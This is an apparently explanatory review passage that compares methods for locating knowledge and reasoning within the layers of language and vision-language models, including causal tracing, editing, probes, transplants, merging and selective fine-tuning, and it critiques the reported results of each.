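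*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced *causal tracing*, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal, and the model predicts "Seattle". The second adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model fail. The third keeps the noise but restores one internal vector to its value from the normal run. The increase in the probability of "Seattle" from the second run to the third measures how much that vector contributes. Because causal tracing restores a component in a failing run, it is closer to a test of sufficiency than zeroing is.

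On average across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a text-only model, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of them. At that position, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer.

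In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored a vector but held the later MLPs at that position to their values from the noisy run. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers then lost its effect. This did not happen when they held attention to its noisy values instead. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies those facts to the last position.

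If a VLM works in the same way, zeroing attention in a higher layer would stop a fact from reaching the answer without changing the weights that store it. That attention module would be like layer 1 of the toy model. A blue cell in an attention-only map is therefore more likely to mark a module that moves facts than one that stores them.

More recent work supports the contrast between MLPs and attention but weakens the case for exact layers. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeated the tracing experiment on the newer Gemma-2-2B and found the largest difference between holding back the MLPs and holding back attention in layers 3 to 10. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris with three differently worded prompts.

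| Prompt | Layer indicated by causal tracing |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |

Rewording a prompt about the Space Needle moved the layer identified by tracing from 18 to 14. There are only a few such examples, but the layer moves by up to eight places while the fact stays the same, so at least some of the tracing result reflects the wording. Benchmarks often use similar phrasing for questions in the same category, so a heatmap row could also depend on phrasing.

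It is also unclear how far the results extend beyond simple facts. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied associations between a subject and an object because these are the easiest to edit and measure. The knowledge used to count objects or judge their positions may be distributed differently across layers.

### Editing a fact where tracing did not find it

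If causal tracing shows where a fact is stored, that should be the best place to change it. ROME, an editing method developed by Meng and colleagues, alters one MLP matrix so that the model gives a new, false answer, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used ROME to test this expectation on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a text-only model with 28 layers.

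The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, facts with stronger tracing effects were even slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

One reason is that editing nearly always works. ROME achieved an average of 99% of the largest possible change at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But this cannot be the only reason, because Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance. Locating facts by zeroing internal vectors, which is closer to what Liu and colleagues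 do, did not help either.

Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could hold a given fact equally well. An edit at one layer can also override information from other layers. Hase and colleagues do not conclude that tracing is wrong. Tracing measures where information about a fact appears during normal processing, while editing measures where a change can alter the answer.

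Two later studies extend this result. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in missing words instead of always writing from left to right. In LLaDA, tracing effects and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because editing kept working in layers well beyond those where tracing found a strong effect. The LLaDA result compares averages across layers, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing an individual fact helps predict how well an edit to it will work, so the two findings are compatible.

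Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed that a successful edit can easily mislead. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. A common procedure trains a small classifier on each head's output to separate true answers from false ones, picks the 16 heads where this works best, and adds a fixed vector to each. This made the model's answers significantly more truthful and informative than adding vectors at 16 random heads did (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

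They then searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads. The 16 random heads now did about as well as the selected ones, and both came close to matching fine-tuning that wasn't restricted to particular heads. Of 24 heads drawn at random and edited one at a time, five worked as well as full fine-tuning, though the classifier had not done well on any of the five. The selected heads had seemed special because the earlier edit was weak.

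Even a large and reliable gain from switching off a layer shows only that the change improves the answers. The errors could originate in another layer, and changing a third layer might correct them just as well.

### Copies and compensation

In the toy model, the map missed the stored fact because either copy was enough on its own. Trained models may also respond actively to damage. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) took a text-only model with 7 billion parameters and replaced the attention output of one layer at a time with outputs from other prompts. They then measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the word the intact model would have chosen.

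"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" gives an example in which replacing the attention output of layer 18 made the attention module of layer 20 contribute much more than before. This response is the Hydra effect. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading word, also lowered it less when the attention layers had raised it less. In the middle layers, where both responses were strongest, the two together restored about 70% of the lost score.

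A heatmap can miss a layer's contribution when later layers compensate for its removal. Suppose a layer adds 10 points to the right answer, which leads by 4. Without compensation, removing the layer would leave the right answer 6 points behind. If later layers restore 7 of the 10 points, the right answer still leads by 1. The sensitivity score for that question is then 0, although the layer contributed more than twice the original lead.

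McGrath and colleagues distinguish a layer's *direct effect*, which is what it adds directly to the score, from its *total effect*, which also includes how later layers respond. A heatmap shows a form of total effect. Over 1,209 factual prompts, the two measures agreed poorly except in the late layers, and the direct effect was larger for most prompts and layers. They conclude that a model may be more likely to withstand the removal of components that are important when it is intact, so a pale column is weak evidence that a layer does nothing.

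Zeroing one of the late MLPs that lower the leading word's score could raise accuracy on questions where the MLP lowers it too much, as with layer 4 in the toy model. The same MLP might normally keep the model from being overconfident, a benefit that accuracy does not measure. This explanation of gains would apply to Liu and colleagues' attention maps only if some attention modules play a similar role, which McGrath and colleagues did not establish.

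The effect of a lesion can reverse depending on what else is damaged. Zavaglia and colleagues describe the Sprague effect, in which damage to the visual cortex impairs vision and later damage to the superior colliculus partly restores it. They argue that, strictly, finding out what each region contributes requires testing every combination of intact and damaged regions.

One way to combine such tests is the *Shapley value* from game theory. Starting with every layer off, we switch the layers on one at a time and record how much each one changes accuracy. A layer's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. The table shows the Shapley values for the toy model, with a tie between Portugal and Spain counted as 50% accuracy.

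| Layer | What it does | Sensitivity score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries the outline | −80 | +45.8 |
| 2 | Holds the fact | 0 | +10.8 |
| 3 | Holds the same fact | 0 | +10.8 |
| 4 | Favours Spain | +20 | −37.5 |

The signs are reversed because one column shows the effect of removing a layer and the other shows the effect of adding it. Testing every combination reveals the two hidden copies, but it does not separate storage from transport. Layer 1 still has by far the highest value because a fact is useless without the outline.

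A 32-layer model has about 4.3 billion combinations of active and removed layers, so researchers would have to sample orders at random. The problem of unfamiliar inputs would also be severe, since a VLM with half its layers off may give no usable answers. Testing pairs is more practical. To search for hidden copies, researchers would pair layers that each appear unimportant and check whether removing both causes a large loss. Liu and colleagues' two-layer tests don't do this, because they always began with a layer whose removal seemed to help.

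### The vision encoder has no rows or columns

Liu and colleagues left the vision encoder unchanged because they consider it already well optimised. They suggest that interference arises mainly when the language model combines image and text and carries out the task. Their maps cannot test this suggestion, because that would require altering the vision encoder as well and comparing the results.

The encoder's layers do seem to differ in how useful they are for each task. In *Rethinking Visual Layer Selection in Multimodal LLMs*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained 24 small VLMs, each using image features from a different layer of a 24-layer CLIP encoder. The table gives some of the scores in per cent. RefCOCO tests whether a model can locate an object from a description.

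| Encoder layer used | TextVQA (reading) | CV-Bench (spatial) | RefCOCO (locating) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.3 | 41.7 | 9.3 |
| 12 | 16.6 | 41.8 | 11.2 |
| 18 | 31.4 | 47.3 | 17.0 |
| 19 | 18.3 | 45.7 | 18.2 |
| 20 | 32.1 | 47.3 | 18.5 |
| 23 | 33.7 | 44.3 | 17.1 |
| 24 | 30.6 | 46.7 | 17.1 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that reading needs deep layers, while shallow and middle layers are better for counting and judging positions. The result for reading is convincing, since accuracy stays below 10% for the first ten layers and rises above 30% near the end. The advantage of the middle layers is less certain, because on CV-Bench layer 18 beats layer 23 by 3 points but layer 24 by only 0.6. The reading score also drops by 13 points at layer 19 and recovers at layer 20, which suggests that the scores, each from a single training run, are quite noisy.

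These scores also reflect all of the encoder's processing up to a given layer. Features from layer 23 have already passed through the 22 layers before it, so the table shows how much processing is needed for reading, but not which layers perform it.

The encoder could account for much of the difference between tasks. If a VLM counts badly because its encoder loses small objects, no change to the language model can restore them. A language model layer that appears essential for reading may only pass on letters that the encoder has already recognised. Claims about where knowledge is located that rely on these maps can therefore cover, at most, the language model's part of the task.

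### What a comparative reading can support

Heatmaps can identify what caused a drop in performance more reliably than the studies of brain damage that inspired much of this criticism. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* gives the example of the patient H.M., who had severe difficulty forming new memories after surgeons removed part of both his temporal lobes, including most of the hippocampus. Researchers inferred that the hippocampus is crucial for acquiring memories, but they could not rule out that earlier problems in his brain had contributed to his difficulty. With a VLM, researchers can test the same model on the same questions before and after an intervention, and undo the damage exactly, so they can attribute a drop larger than chance to the intervention.

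Comparing tasks at the same layer removes some of the other difficulties. In the invented heatmap, disabling layer 3 lowers geography accuracy by 14 points more than counting accuracy. For the other three layers, the average difference is 4.3 points. Geography therefore loses about 10 points more at layer 3 than its general fragility would predict. Damage that affects both tasks equally cancels out of this figure, but not if one task has more accuracy to lose, so the comparison works best between tasks with similar starting scores.

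The result supports only the claim that, with the rest of the model intact, geography relies more on layer 3's attention than counting does. This would be true even if layer 3 only carried information, so it does not show where the knowledge is stored or whether other layers hold copies of it.

Li and colleagues interpret their own maps in roughly this way, comparing change rates across layers and visual attributes rather than treating them as absolute measures. To locate reasoning, they skipped whole layers of the language model on text-only mathematics problems and found the largest losses in the last third of the stack. They present the division into early, middle and late thirds as a rough guide for further experiments, not as precise boundaries. The shifts of several layers that *KnowledgeDebugger* found also matter less for a claim about a third of the stack.

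Some evidence suggests that disabling components and tracing information lead to similar broad conclusions. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, disabling MLPs gave nearly the same profile across layers as causal tracing, with correlations of 0.95 for LLaDA and 0.98 for Dream. Both methods altered ten neighbouring layers at a time, which smooths the profiles and makes high correlations easier to obtain. The agreement is therefore good evidence for a broad region but weak evidence for any single layer. It also concerns MLPs and factual recall, so it does not directly support attention maps of visual tasks.

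McGrath and colleagues found that later layers usually compensate for only part of what a lesion removes, so a map still contains some information about the intact model. A large loss is more informative than a blank cell because it remains after any compensation.

A heatmap may also be more informative about tasks than about layers. *From Action to Cognition* defends lesion studies on similar grounds, arguing that they have mainly identified the separate components of a mental ability, not where these are in the brain. Many such studies paid little attention to the exact site of the damage. If the same interventions reliably affect a VLM's performance on two mathematics tasks differently, the tasks probably do not rely on exactly the same processes, whichever layers are involved.

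Some uses of sensitivity heatmaps don't require a theory of what a layer contains. Before removing a brain tumour, surgeons may stimulate a site to see whether the patient loses an ability, and avoid cutting there if so. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* points out that the patient may still lose the ability if the surgeon removes tissue elsewhere. Similarly, when someone is making a VLM smaller, a large and reliable drop in task performance when a layer is disrupted is a good reason to keep that layer, but keeping it does not guarantee that the ability will survive the removal of other layers.

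## Testing a map with probes, layer transplants and targeted training

A heatmap might show that accuracy on geography questions falls when attention is removed from layer twelve. Probes, layer transplants and targeted training can then test what that layer has to do with geography.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a layer's vectors, for example to tell which country a picture shows. If it works on new pictures, the layer's vectors contain that information in a form the probe can read. In a *transplant*, the test of sufficiency described earlier, researchers copy the layer's weights into a related model that is bad at geography and check whether some of the skill transfers. In *targeted training*, they train only the chosen layer on geography questions. If this helps as much as training the whole model, changing that layer is enough to improve the skill.

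Probes, layer transplants and targeted training can all succeed at a layer that does not store the task knowledge. A probe can read information that the model never uses, and a transplanted layer may work only because the receiving model already has everything else the task needs. Training can build a skill into a layer that previously played no part in it, much as Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing had not found them.

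### Probes under reworded questions

In *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, Yu and Lee (2025) showed VLMs photographs of dogs and asked whether each image contained an animal. They trained a probe at every layer to read the dog's breed from the vector at the last position of the prompt. They then changed the question and, without retraining the probes, recorded at which layers accuracy fell.

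Replacing "show" with "feature" in the question alters only the wording. Replacing "animal" with "plane" alters the meaning and the correct answer. Asking for 1 or 0 instead of yes or no alters only the form of the answer. In the 32-layer LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first four layers hardly reacted to any rewording, but the change to "feature" lowered accuracy by about 40% at layer 13. In deeper layers, accuracy recovered after changes of wording but stayed low after the change to "plane". When only the answer format changed, accuracy rose from layer 12 to 15 and then fell. Yu and Lee infer that the model has computed its answer by layer 15 and that later layers put it into words.

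| Stage | LLaVA-1.5-7B (32 layers) | Qwen2-VL-7B (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Taking in the image | 1–4 | 1 |
| Combining it with the wording | 5–11 | 2–10 |
| Reasoning about the answer | 12–15 | 10–20 |
| Formatting the answer | 16–32 | 21–28 |

Yu and Lee's abstract combines the two middle stages, so other papers may cite a three-stage account. LLaVA-Next followed nearly the same pattern as LLaVA-1.5. Yu and Lee attribute the different stage boundaries in Qwen2-VL to the architecture of its language model. But Qwen2-VL also differs from the LLaVA models in its training data and image handling, so three models are too few to isolate the cause.

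The measurements don't fully support the names of the stages. A fall in probe accuracy shows that the vectors moved from where they were when the probe was trained, which can happen without any loss of information. Suppose one coordinate is +1 for terriers and −1 for spaniels, and the probe predicts "terrier" whenever it is positive. If the new wording adds 2 to that coordinate for every photograph, the values become 3 and 1. The probe now labels every dog a terrier, although a new threshold at 2 would separate the breeds perfectly. Retraining the probes on each reworded question would distinguish such a shift from a real loss of information.

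The breed, which the probes track, is also irrelevant to the question, because a terrier and a spaniel are both animals. The probes may still be a fair guide to how the wording affects the vector, but they measure reasoning only indirectly.

### Readable information that the model does not use

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compares probes with activation patching in a 12-layer vision transformer trained to count squares and rectangles. One test replaced the vector at an object's position in a one-object image with the vector from the same position in an image that also contained a second object. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, although that position held one object in both images. Probes predicted the total poorly from these middle-layer vectors. In the final layers, probes predicted it with over 90% accuracy, but swapping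 the vectors no longer affected the answer.

The position that the model uses for its final answer showed a similar mismatch. Probes could decode the count there by the middle layers, but patching that position changed the answer only in layers near the end. A probe alone would therefore have pointed to the wrong layers for both kinds of position. Huang and Chang patched only 20 image pairs in a model far simpler than a VLM, but the mismatch also occurs in larger models.

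In Chameleon-7B, which processes images and text together, a probe separated spatial from symbolic problems perfectly at all 32 layers, according to *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026). Changing layer 5 had a larger effect than changing any other single layer, but the probe's scores could not show this because they were the same at every layer. With only 250 problems of each kind, the two sets may also have been easy to tell apart by their wording.

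*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a related result for a text-only model, Gemma-2-9B. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on changed up to 27% of outputs. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

However, probes and interventions can agree on a region. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) studied spatial reasoning in VLMs and found that spatial information was easiest to decode at layers 20 to 24. Interventions began to affect the answer at about the depth where this information first became decodable. This suggests that the layer where a probe's accuracy starts to rise may be a better guide to where interventions take effect than the layer where it peaks.

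### Task type at layer 21 of Qwen3-VL

Zhou (2026), in *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models*, used a probe to choose one of the 36 layers in Qwen3-VL-8B and then intervened at that layer. The test questions are about simple shapes on a four-by-four grid and fall into seven types, such as counting, comparison and completing a pattern. The probe predicted a question's type from the average of the model's vectors at all positions.

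| Layers | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | 34.1% |
| 6–11 | 58.6% |
| 12–17 | 85.4% |
| 21 | 99.37% |
| 22–23 | 98.8% |
| 24–35 | 96.5% |

Random guessing would score 14.3%. Scores clearly rise steeply through the first half of the layers, but the choice of layer 21 over its neighbours depends on a difference of about half a percentage point, or roughly nine of the 1,500 test questions.

High accuracy on this task also requires little reasoning. Each type has its own question templates, so a phrase such as "how many" can be enough to identify it. Training the same probe with the images removed would show how much of its accuracy comes from the words.

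Zhou next trained a sparse autoencoder at layer 21. This is a network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few learned directions, called features. Here it uses 32 at a time out of 32,768. One set of features was more active on pattern questions than on others, and a second set distinguished complex reasoning from plain captioning. The published formula for changing a set S is

h′ = h + Σ_{j∈S} (s − 1) z_j f_j,

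where f_j is a feature's direction, z_j is its activity and s is the scale. A scale of 2 doubles the features and a scale of 0 removes them. Removing the pattern set changed 57% of the model's answers, and removing both sets changed 77%.

Doubling the pattern set raised test accuracy by 0.37 points, while changing both sets together lowered it by 1.71 points. Zhou concludes that useful features can interfere with each other when combined. The gain is too small to distinguish from chance, since the intervention changed more than 11% of the answers. But the loss recurred on four other benchmarks and reached 6.3 points on NLVR2, where the model judges whether a statement is true of two photographs.

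A more serious problem is that the comparison used different scales for the two sets. To keep the two changes equally large, Zhou used a scale of 2 for the pattern set, which doubles its features according to the formula, and 0.5 for the combined set, which halves them. Weakening useful features should lower accuracy even if they don't interfere with each other. But the experiments may not have followed the formula exactly, because at layer 10 a scale of 1, which should change nothing, lowered accuracy by 16 points. Until that discrepancy is resolved, the result is weak evidence about combining features.

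The probe could read the task type at the question's positions, but the interventions changed only the image tokens. The prompt puts the image before the question, so the image tokens cannot reflect what the question asks. Pattern questions come with a panel of coloured tiles, and one of the pattern features is active on exactly those tiles. This feature may detect the panel without helping to work out the missing colour.

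### Replacing LLaVA's layers with LLaMA's

In *Bring Reason to Vision*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-Next-LLaMA3-8B, the model used for most of Liu and colleagues' heatmaps. (They are not the group that compared layers of the CLIP encoder.) LLaVA-Next's makers started with LLaMA 3 as the language model and trained it further on images and text. Replacing one of its attention modules or MLPs with the LLaMA 3 original is therefore a gentler intervention than zeroing it, because the swap removes what visual training added there but leaves a working module in place.

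Chen and colleagues tested each altered model on MathVista, which includes both general questions about images and mathematical questions. Restoring LLaMA's weights in early layers lowered accuracy on the general questions more than restoring them in later layers did. They conclude that the perceptual ability gained in visual training is mostly in the early layers. The experiment supports this better than zeroing could, because a loss must come from undoing visual training rather than from removing the module. However, the restored module receives vectors from neighbouring modules that have changed since LLaMA's training.

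Accuracy on the mathematical questions rose when they restored LLaMA's weights. They infer that visual training improved perception at the expense of reasoning. If so, that training may have created some of the interference that Liu and colleagues later reported in the same model. But the gain could also come from a base score that was low by chance, which would make the whole row positive. Giving both language models the same mathematics problems in text would test more directly whether LLaVA-Next had lost reasoning ability.

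For the second map, they mixed in weights from Dart, a version of LLaMA 3 trained on mathematics:

W_merged = 0.9 W_LLaVA + 0.1 W_Dart.

Merging requires no further training. It raised accuracy on MathVista's mathematical questions from 25.4% to 28.9% but lowered accuracy on its general questions from 51.7% to 48.7%. The merged model's answers to geometry and algebra questions were more than two and a half times as long as the original model's, and accuracy rose most on the question types where answers lengthened most. The transferred skill may therefore be largely a habit of writing out steps.

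The formula also removes a tenth of LLaVA's visual training. If that training harms mathematics, removing part of it could explain some of the gain. Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning*, similarly object that merging in general mixes what the donor learned in a given stage of training with differences that already existed. Here, the removal probably explains little of the gain, because Chen and colleagues merged several other reasoning models in the same proportion, and three of them raised mathematical accuracy by 0.5 points or less. Most of the gain with Dart must therefore come from Dart.

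To locate the new ability, they restored LLaVA's own weights in the merged model, one module at a time. They report that later layers mattered more for mathematics, but they describe the range in two ways. In the figure caption, they describe a significant drop from layer 5 onwards, which covers most of the stack, but in the text they refer to the later five or more layers. The conclusion that reasoning is in the middle-to-late layers fits the caption better.

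Merging gained 3.5 points in total, or about 19 of some 540 questions, which is too little to locate with much precision. Spread evenly over the 64 attention and MLP modules, the gain is less than a third of a question per module. If 5% of answers flip when one module changes, the standard error of each heatmap cell is about one point, or five questions. A large drop at a single layer would therefore mean either that the modules depend strongly on one another or that the cell is noisy.

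### How merging changed the map

Chen and colleagues also disabled modules by setting every weight to 1/N, the uniform replacement that Liu and colleagues used later. In the original LLaVA-Next, disabling early-to-middle modules lowered scores by up to 25 points on general questions and 10 on mathematical ones. In the merged model, disabling modules lowered mathematical scores more at almost every layer, while the pattern for general questions stayed much the same. Chen and colleagues conclude that merging brought reasoning into nearly all layers.

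As with Liu and colleagues' MLP results, the merged model's higher starting score could produce part of this change. If disabling a module drops both models to 15% on the mathematical questions, the original loses 10.4 points and the merged model loses 13.9. This explanation applies only to modules that cause a large loss when disabled. For other modules, larger losses could come from longer answers, in which errors build up.

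The benefit of merging also depends on the host model. Adding Dart to Idefics2-8B, a VLM built on Mistral, lowered its mathematical accuracy on MathVista by 0.4 or 1.3 points, depending on the version of Dart. Chen and colleagues suggest that Idefics2 had already seen much of the same kind of training data. A failed transplant is therefore weak evidence that the donor's layers lack a skill.

### Transplanting the results of reinforcement learning

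Li and colleagues used transplants to find out what reinforcement learning adds to a VLM. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for solving problems correctly, and it usually follows a first stage in which the model imitates worked solutions. They had the models from before and after reinforcement learning for three published training recipes, all based on Qwen. The second model in each pair was trained from the first, so any difference in their weights comes from reinforcement learning. This avoids the problem that Ji and colleagues describe.

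Their earlier tests, which swapped image tokens and skipped layers, had linked vision to the early and middle thirds of the stack and reasoning to the late third. They cautioned in their appendix that "High sensitivity indicates necessity under intervention, not sufficiency or exclusive responsibility." The transplants were meant to go further. They copied whole regions from the later model into the earlier one and measured three abilities:

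- *Vision* is the share of general questions that the model answers correctly with the image but wrongly with a black image.
- *Vision-to-reasoning alignment* is the share of mathematical questions that it answers correctly both from the image and from a written description of it.
- *Reasoning* is accuracy on mathematics problems in text.

The table gives the changes from the earlier model in percentage points, for the OpenMMReasoner, MMR1 and Revisual recipes in that order. The changes are calculated from the published scores because two of the published differences do not match those scores.

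| Regions copied | Alignment | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Middle and late | +4, +5, +3 | +3, +1, +4 |
| Early and middle | +8, +4, +2 | 0, +4, +3 |
| Early and late | 0, +11, −5 | −5, +12, +7 |
| Early only | +2, +10, 0 | −5, +19, +4 |
| Middle only | +3, +6, +4 | +2, −4, +5 |
| Late only | +3, +4, +2 | −5, +4, +3 |
| All (the later model) | +6, +8, +3 | 0, +2, +7 |

Li and colleagues emphasise the first row, the only one in which all six changes are gains, and conclude that the middle and late layers carry improvements that transfer between models. However, copying the early and middle layers gave five gains and one tie, and the average change is nearly the same in both rows. The hybrid they favour also lost 5 and 7 points on vision in two of the three recipes.

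Every score is a whole number, which suggests that each test had only 100 questions. With 100 questions, if 10% of answers flip, the standard error of a change is about 3 points, as large as most of the gains in the first row. If gains and losses were equally likely and independent, there would be about a 9% chance that at least one of the six hybrids gained on all six measures. The true chance is probably higher because all the hybrids for a recipe share one base score.

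Two results are hard to explain as a simple transfer of skill. With OpenMMReasoner, reinforcement learning did not change the reasoning score, so the 3-point gain in the first row cannot be a copy of an improvement in the donor. With MMR1, copying only the early layers raised reasoning from 60% to 79%, while the donor scored 62%. This 19-point gain is too large to be noise on 100 questions. It may come from a change in the length or format of the answers, which Li and colleagues could check from the saved outputs.

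### Preventing a region from learning

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning for OpenMMReasoner with one region frozen, so that training could not change its weights. If the improvement depends on changes to the late layers, freezing them should prevent it. The last column shows average accuracy on MathVista and two similar benchmarks, MathVision and MathVerse.

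| Model | Vision | Alignment | Reasoning | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34 | 21 | 26 | 34.0 |
| After, nothing frozen | 33 | 29 | 34 | 33.3 |
| After, early layers frozen | 35 | 31 | 36 | 34.6 |
| After, middle layers frozen | 25 | 29 | 38 | 32.6 |
| After, late layers frozen | 30 | 27 | 34 | 33.2 |

The table does not support Li and colleagues' claim that freezing the late layers eliminates the gains. With those layers frozen, the model reached 34% on reasoning, the same as with nothing frozen, and kept 6 of the 8 points gained in alignment. Freezing the middle layers gave the highest reasoning score. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced no average gain on the three benchmarks, so there was no average gain for freezing to remove.

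The clearest loss is in the vision score, which is 8 points lower when the middle layers are frozen than in the unfrozen model. This drop could come from worse vision or from the model becoming better at guessing the answer without the image, since both lower the score.

The comparison with the unfrozen model may also be unequal. The frozen runs used small batches and short answers to fit on two GPUs, while the unfrozen model appears to be the one released by the OpenMMReasoner team. An unfrozen run with the same reduced settings would separate the effect of freezing from the effect of those settings. The results do fit the weaker claim that the early layers don't have to change for a VLM to benefit from reinforcement learning.

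### Directions inside a layer

A layer may be too large a unit for transplants. In *FRISM*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) divided the weight differences between a reasoning model and its base into components, then added these to Qwen2.5-VL-7B at different strengths. The components within a layer worked best at different strengths. The researchers conclude that reasoning and vision can occupy different directions in the weights of the same layer.

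Ji and colleagues provide better evidence, because they controlled the size of the change. For each weight matrix, they wrote the update from reinforcement learning as a sum,

Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

with the largest term first. They then transferred only the first term, enlarged to the size of the full update. Adding the full update to Qwen3-VL-8B, along with part of the donor's earlier weights, gave 76.7% on MathVista, and using only the first term gave 81.0%. Random directions of the same size averaged 74.1%, below the 75.0% of the unaltered model. In LLaVA-Next, accuracy was 37.4% originally, 39.1% with the full update and 42.2% with the first term.

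Each change was the same size and applied to the same layers, and only its direction differed. A whole-layer transplant may therefore fail because useful and harmful directions cancel out, or succeed even though much of what it copied was unnecessary.

### Training only the layers a map selects

Shi and colleagues tested their map by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about spatial relations. They trained only the 12 of its 28 layers where swapping image tokens had changed the model's counts at all, a method they call VFL-LoRA. LoRA, the light form of fine-tuning that Liu and colleagues compared with TaLo, normally covers every layer. Shi and colleagues compared VFL-LoRA with training all 28 layers and with training only the other 16.

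The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The spatial scores come from CV-Bench, and the scores on other tasks come from ChartQA, MMMU and POPE, which test abilities that the training did not target.

| Layers trained | 3B model, spatial | 3B model, other tasks | 7B model, spatial | 7B model, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 72.2 | 82.1 | 73.3 |
| All | 82.7 | 71.8 | 84.4 | 74.3 |
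| All but the selected layers | 82.0 | 71.9 | 82.7 | 74.0 |
| Selected layers only | 83.5 | 72.9 | 85.0 | 75.0 |

Training the selected layers gave the best published average in every column, but the spatial averages do not match the four sub-scores beside them. Averaging those sub-scores gives 84.2% for the selected layers and 84.0% for all layers in the 3B model, and about 85.4% for both in the 7B model. VFL-LoRA therefore seems to match ordinary LoRA on spatial questions with at most half the trainable weights. On other tasks, it leads by 1.1 points in the 3B model and 0.7 in the 7B model, but these results come from single training runs without error bars.

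The comparison with the remaining layers is more relevant to localisation. In the 3B model, training the selected layers was enough to improve spatial reasoning, but training the remaining layers produced about nine-tenths of that gain, based on simple averages. In the 7B model, the remaining layers produced just over half of the gain, so the choice of layers mattered more.

The sub-scores are the best evidence that the map identified something specific. In the 7B model, the selected layers beat the others by 3.6 points on counting and 2.9 on depth, but by only 0.4 on spatial relations, and they trailed by 0.3 on distance. The 3B model shows a similar pattern. Shi and colleagues chose the layers for their effect on counting, so a large advantage on counting is the expected result if the map is accurate.

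They did not train randomly chosen layers, so the advantage might come from depth alone. The selected layers of the 7B model all lie between 10 and 23, whereas the others include the first ten and the last four. Middle layers may be the best place to train for most visual tasks. Training several random sets of 12 layers from the same range would test this, as would training a set selected for a different ability. *INTERLACE* (2025), a study of pruning, includes a control of this kind, in which the researchers randomly chose the layers to delete and those to fine-tune.

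The map's peaks provide another check, which Shi and colleagues did not use. Locating an object depended most on layer 18, but they left layers 18 and 19 out of spatial training because swapping at those layers did not affect counting. If the map is right, training around layer 18 should improve performance on spatial relations or object location more than on counting.

Researchers may still have to search for the best layers to train. *Mechanistic Interpretability-Guided Selective Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Centimeter-Level Flood Depth Estimation* (2026) ranked eight layers of Llama 3.2 Vision by their apparent importance for judging the depth of flood water. The ranking was not enough to decide which ones to train, so the researchers tried combinations on validation data. One of the two combinations they adopted consists of layers 8, 18, 23, 33 and 38, which are spread over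 most of the stack.

### Broad regions and exact layers

The methods agree best on visual processing and much less on reasoning. Restoring LLaMA's weights, reading out dog breeds and swapping image tokens all indicate that the model processes basic visual information early.

| Evidence | Model | Layers linked to reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probes with a changed answer format (Yu and Lee) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 12–15 of 32 |
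| Probes with a changed answer format (Yu and Lee) | Qwen2-VL-7B | 10–20 of 28 |
| Restoring weights after merging (Chen and colleagues) | LLaVA-Next-8B | From layer 5, or about the last five, of 32 |
| Skipping layers (Li and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19–27 of 28 |
| Probe for task type (Zhou) | Qwen3-VL-8B | 21 of 36 |

The studies disagree partly because they use "reasoning" for different tasks: deciding whether a dog is an animal, solving school mathematics in many steps, and recognising the type of question in a prompt. A model could settle a yes-or-no answer by layer 15 and still need its last layers to carry a calculation from one written step to the next. The models also differ, and Yu and Lee found that the boundaries move between models even with the same method.

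Agreement between methods on the broad order is also weaker evidence than it seems. Most of these models take in the image at the first layer and produce the answer at the last, so almost any method will place vision before the final wording. Two methods that each pick one of three regions at random would agree a third of the time. A more demanding test would remove the general trend from early to late layers, then compare how the methods rank individual layers.

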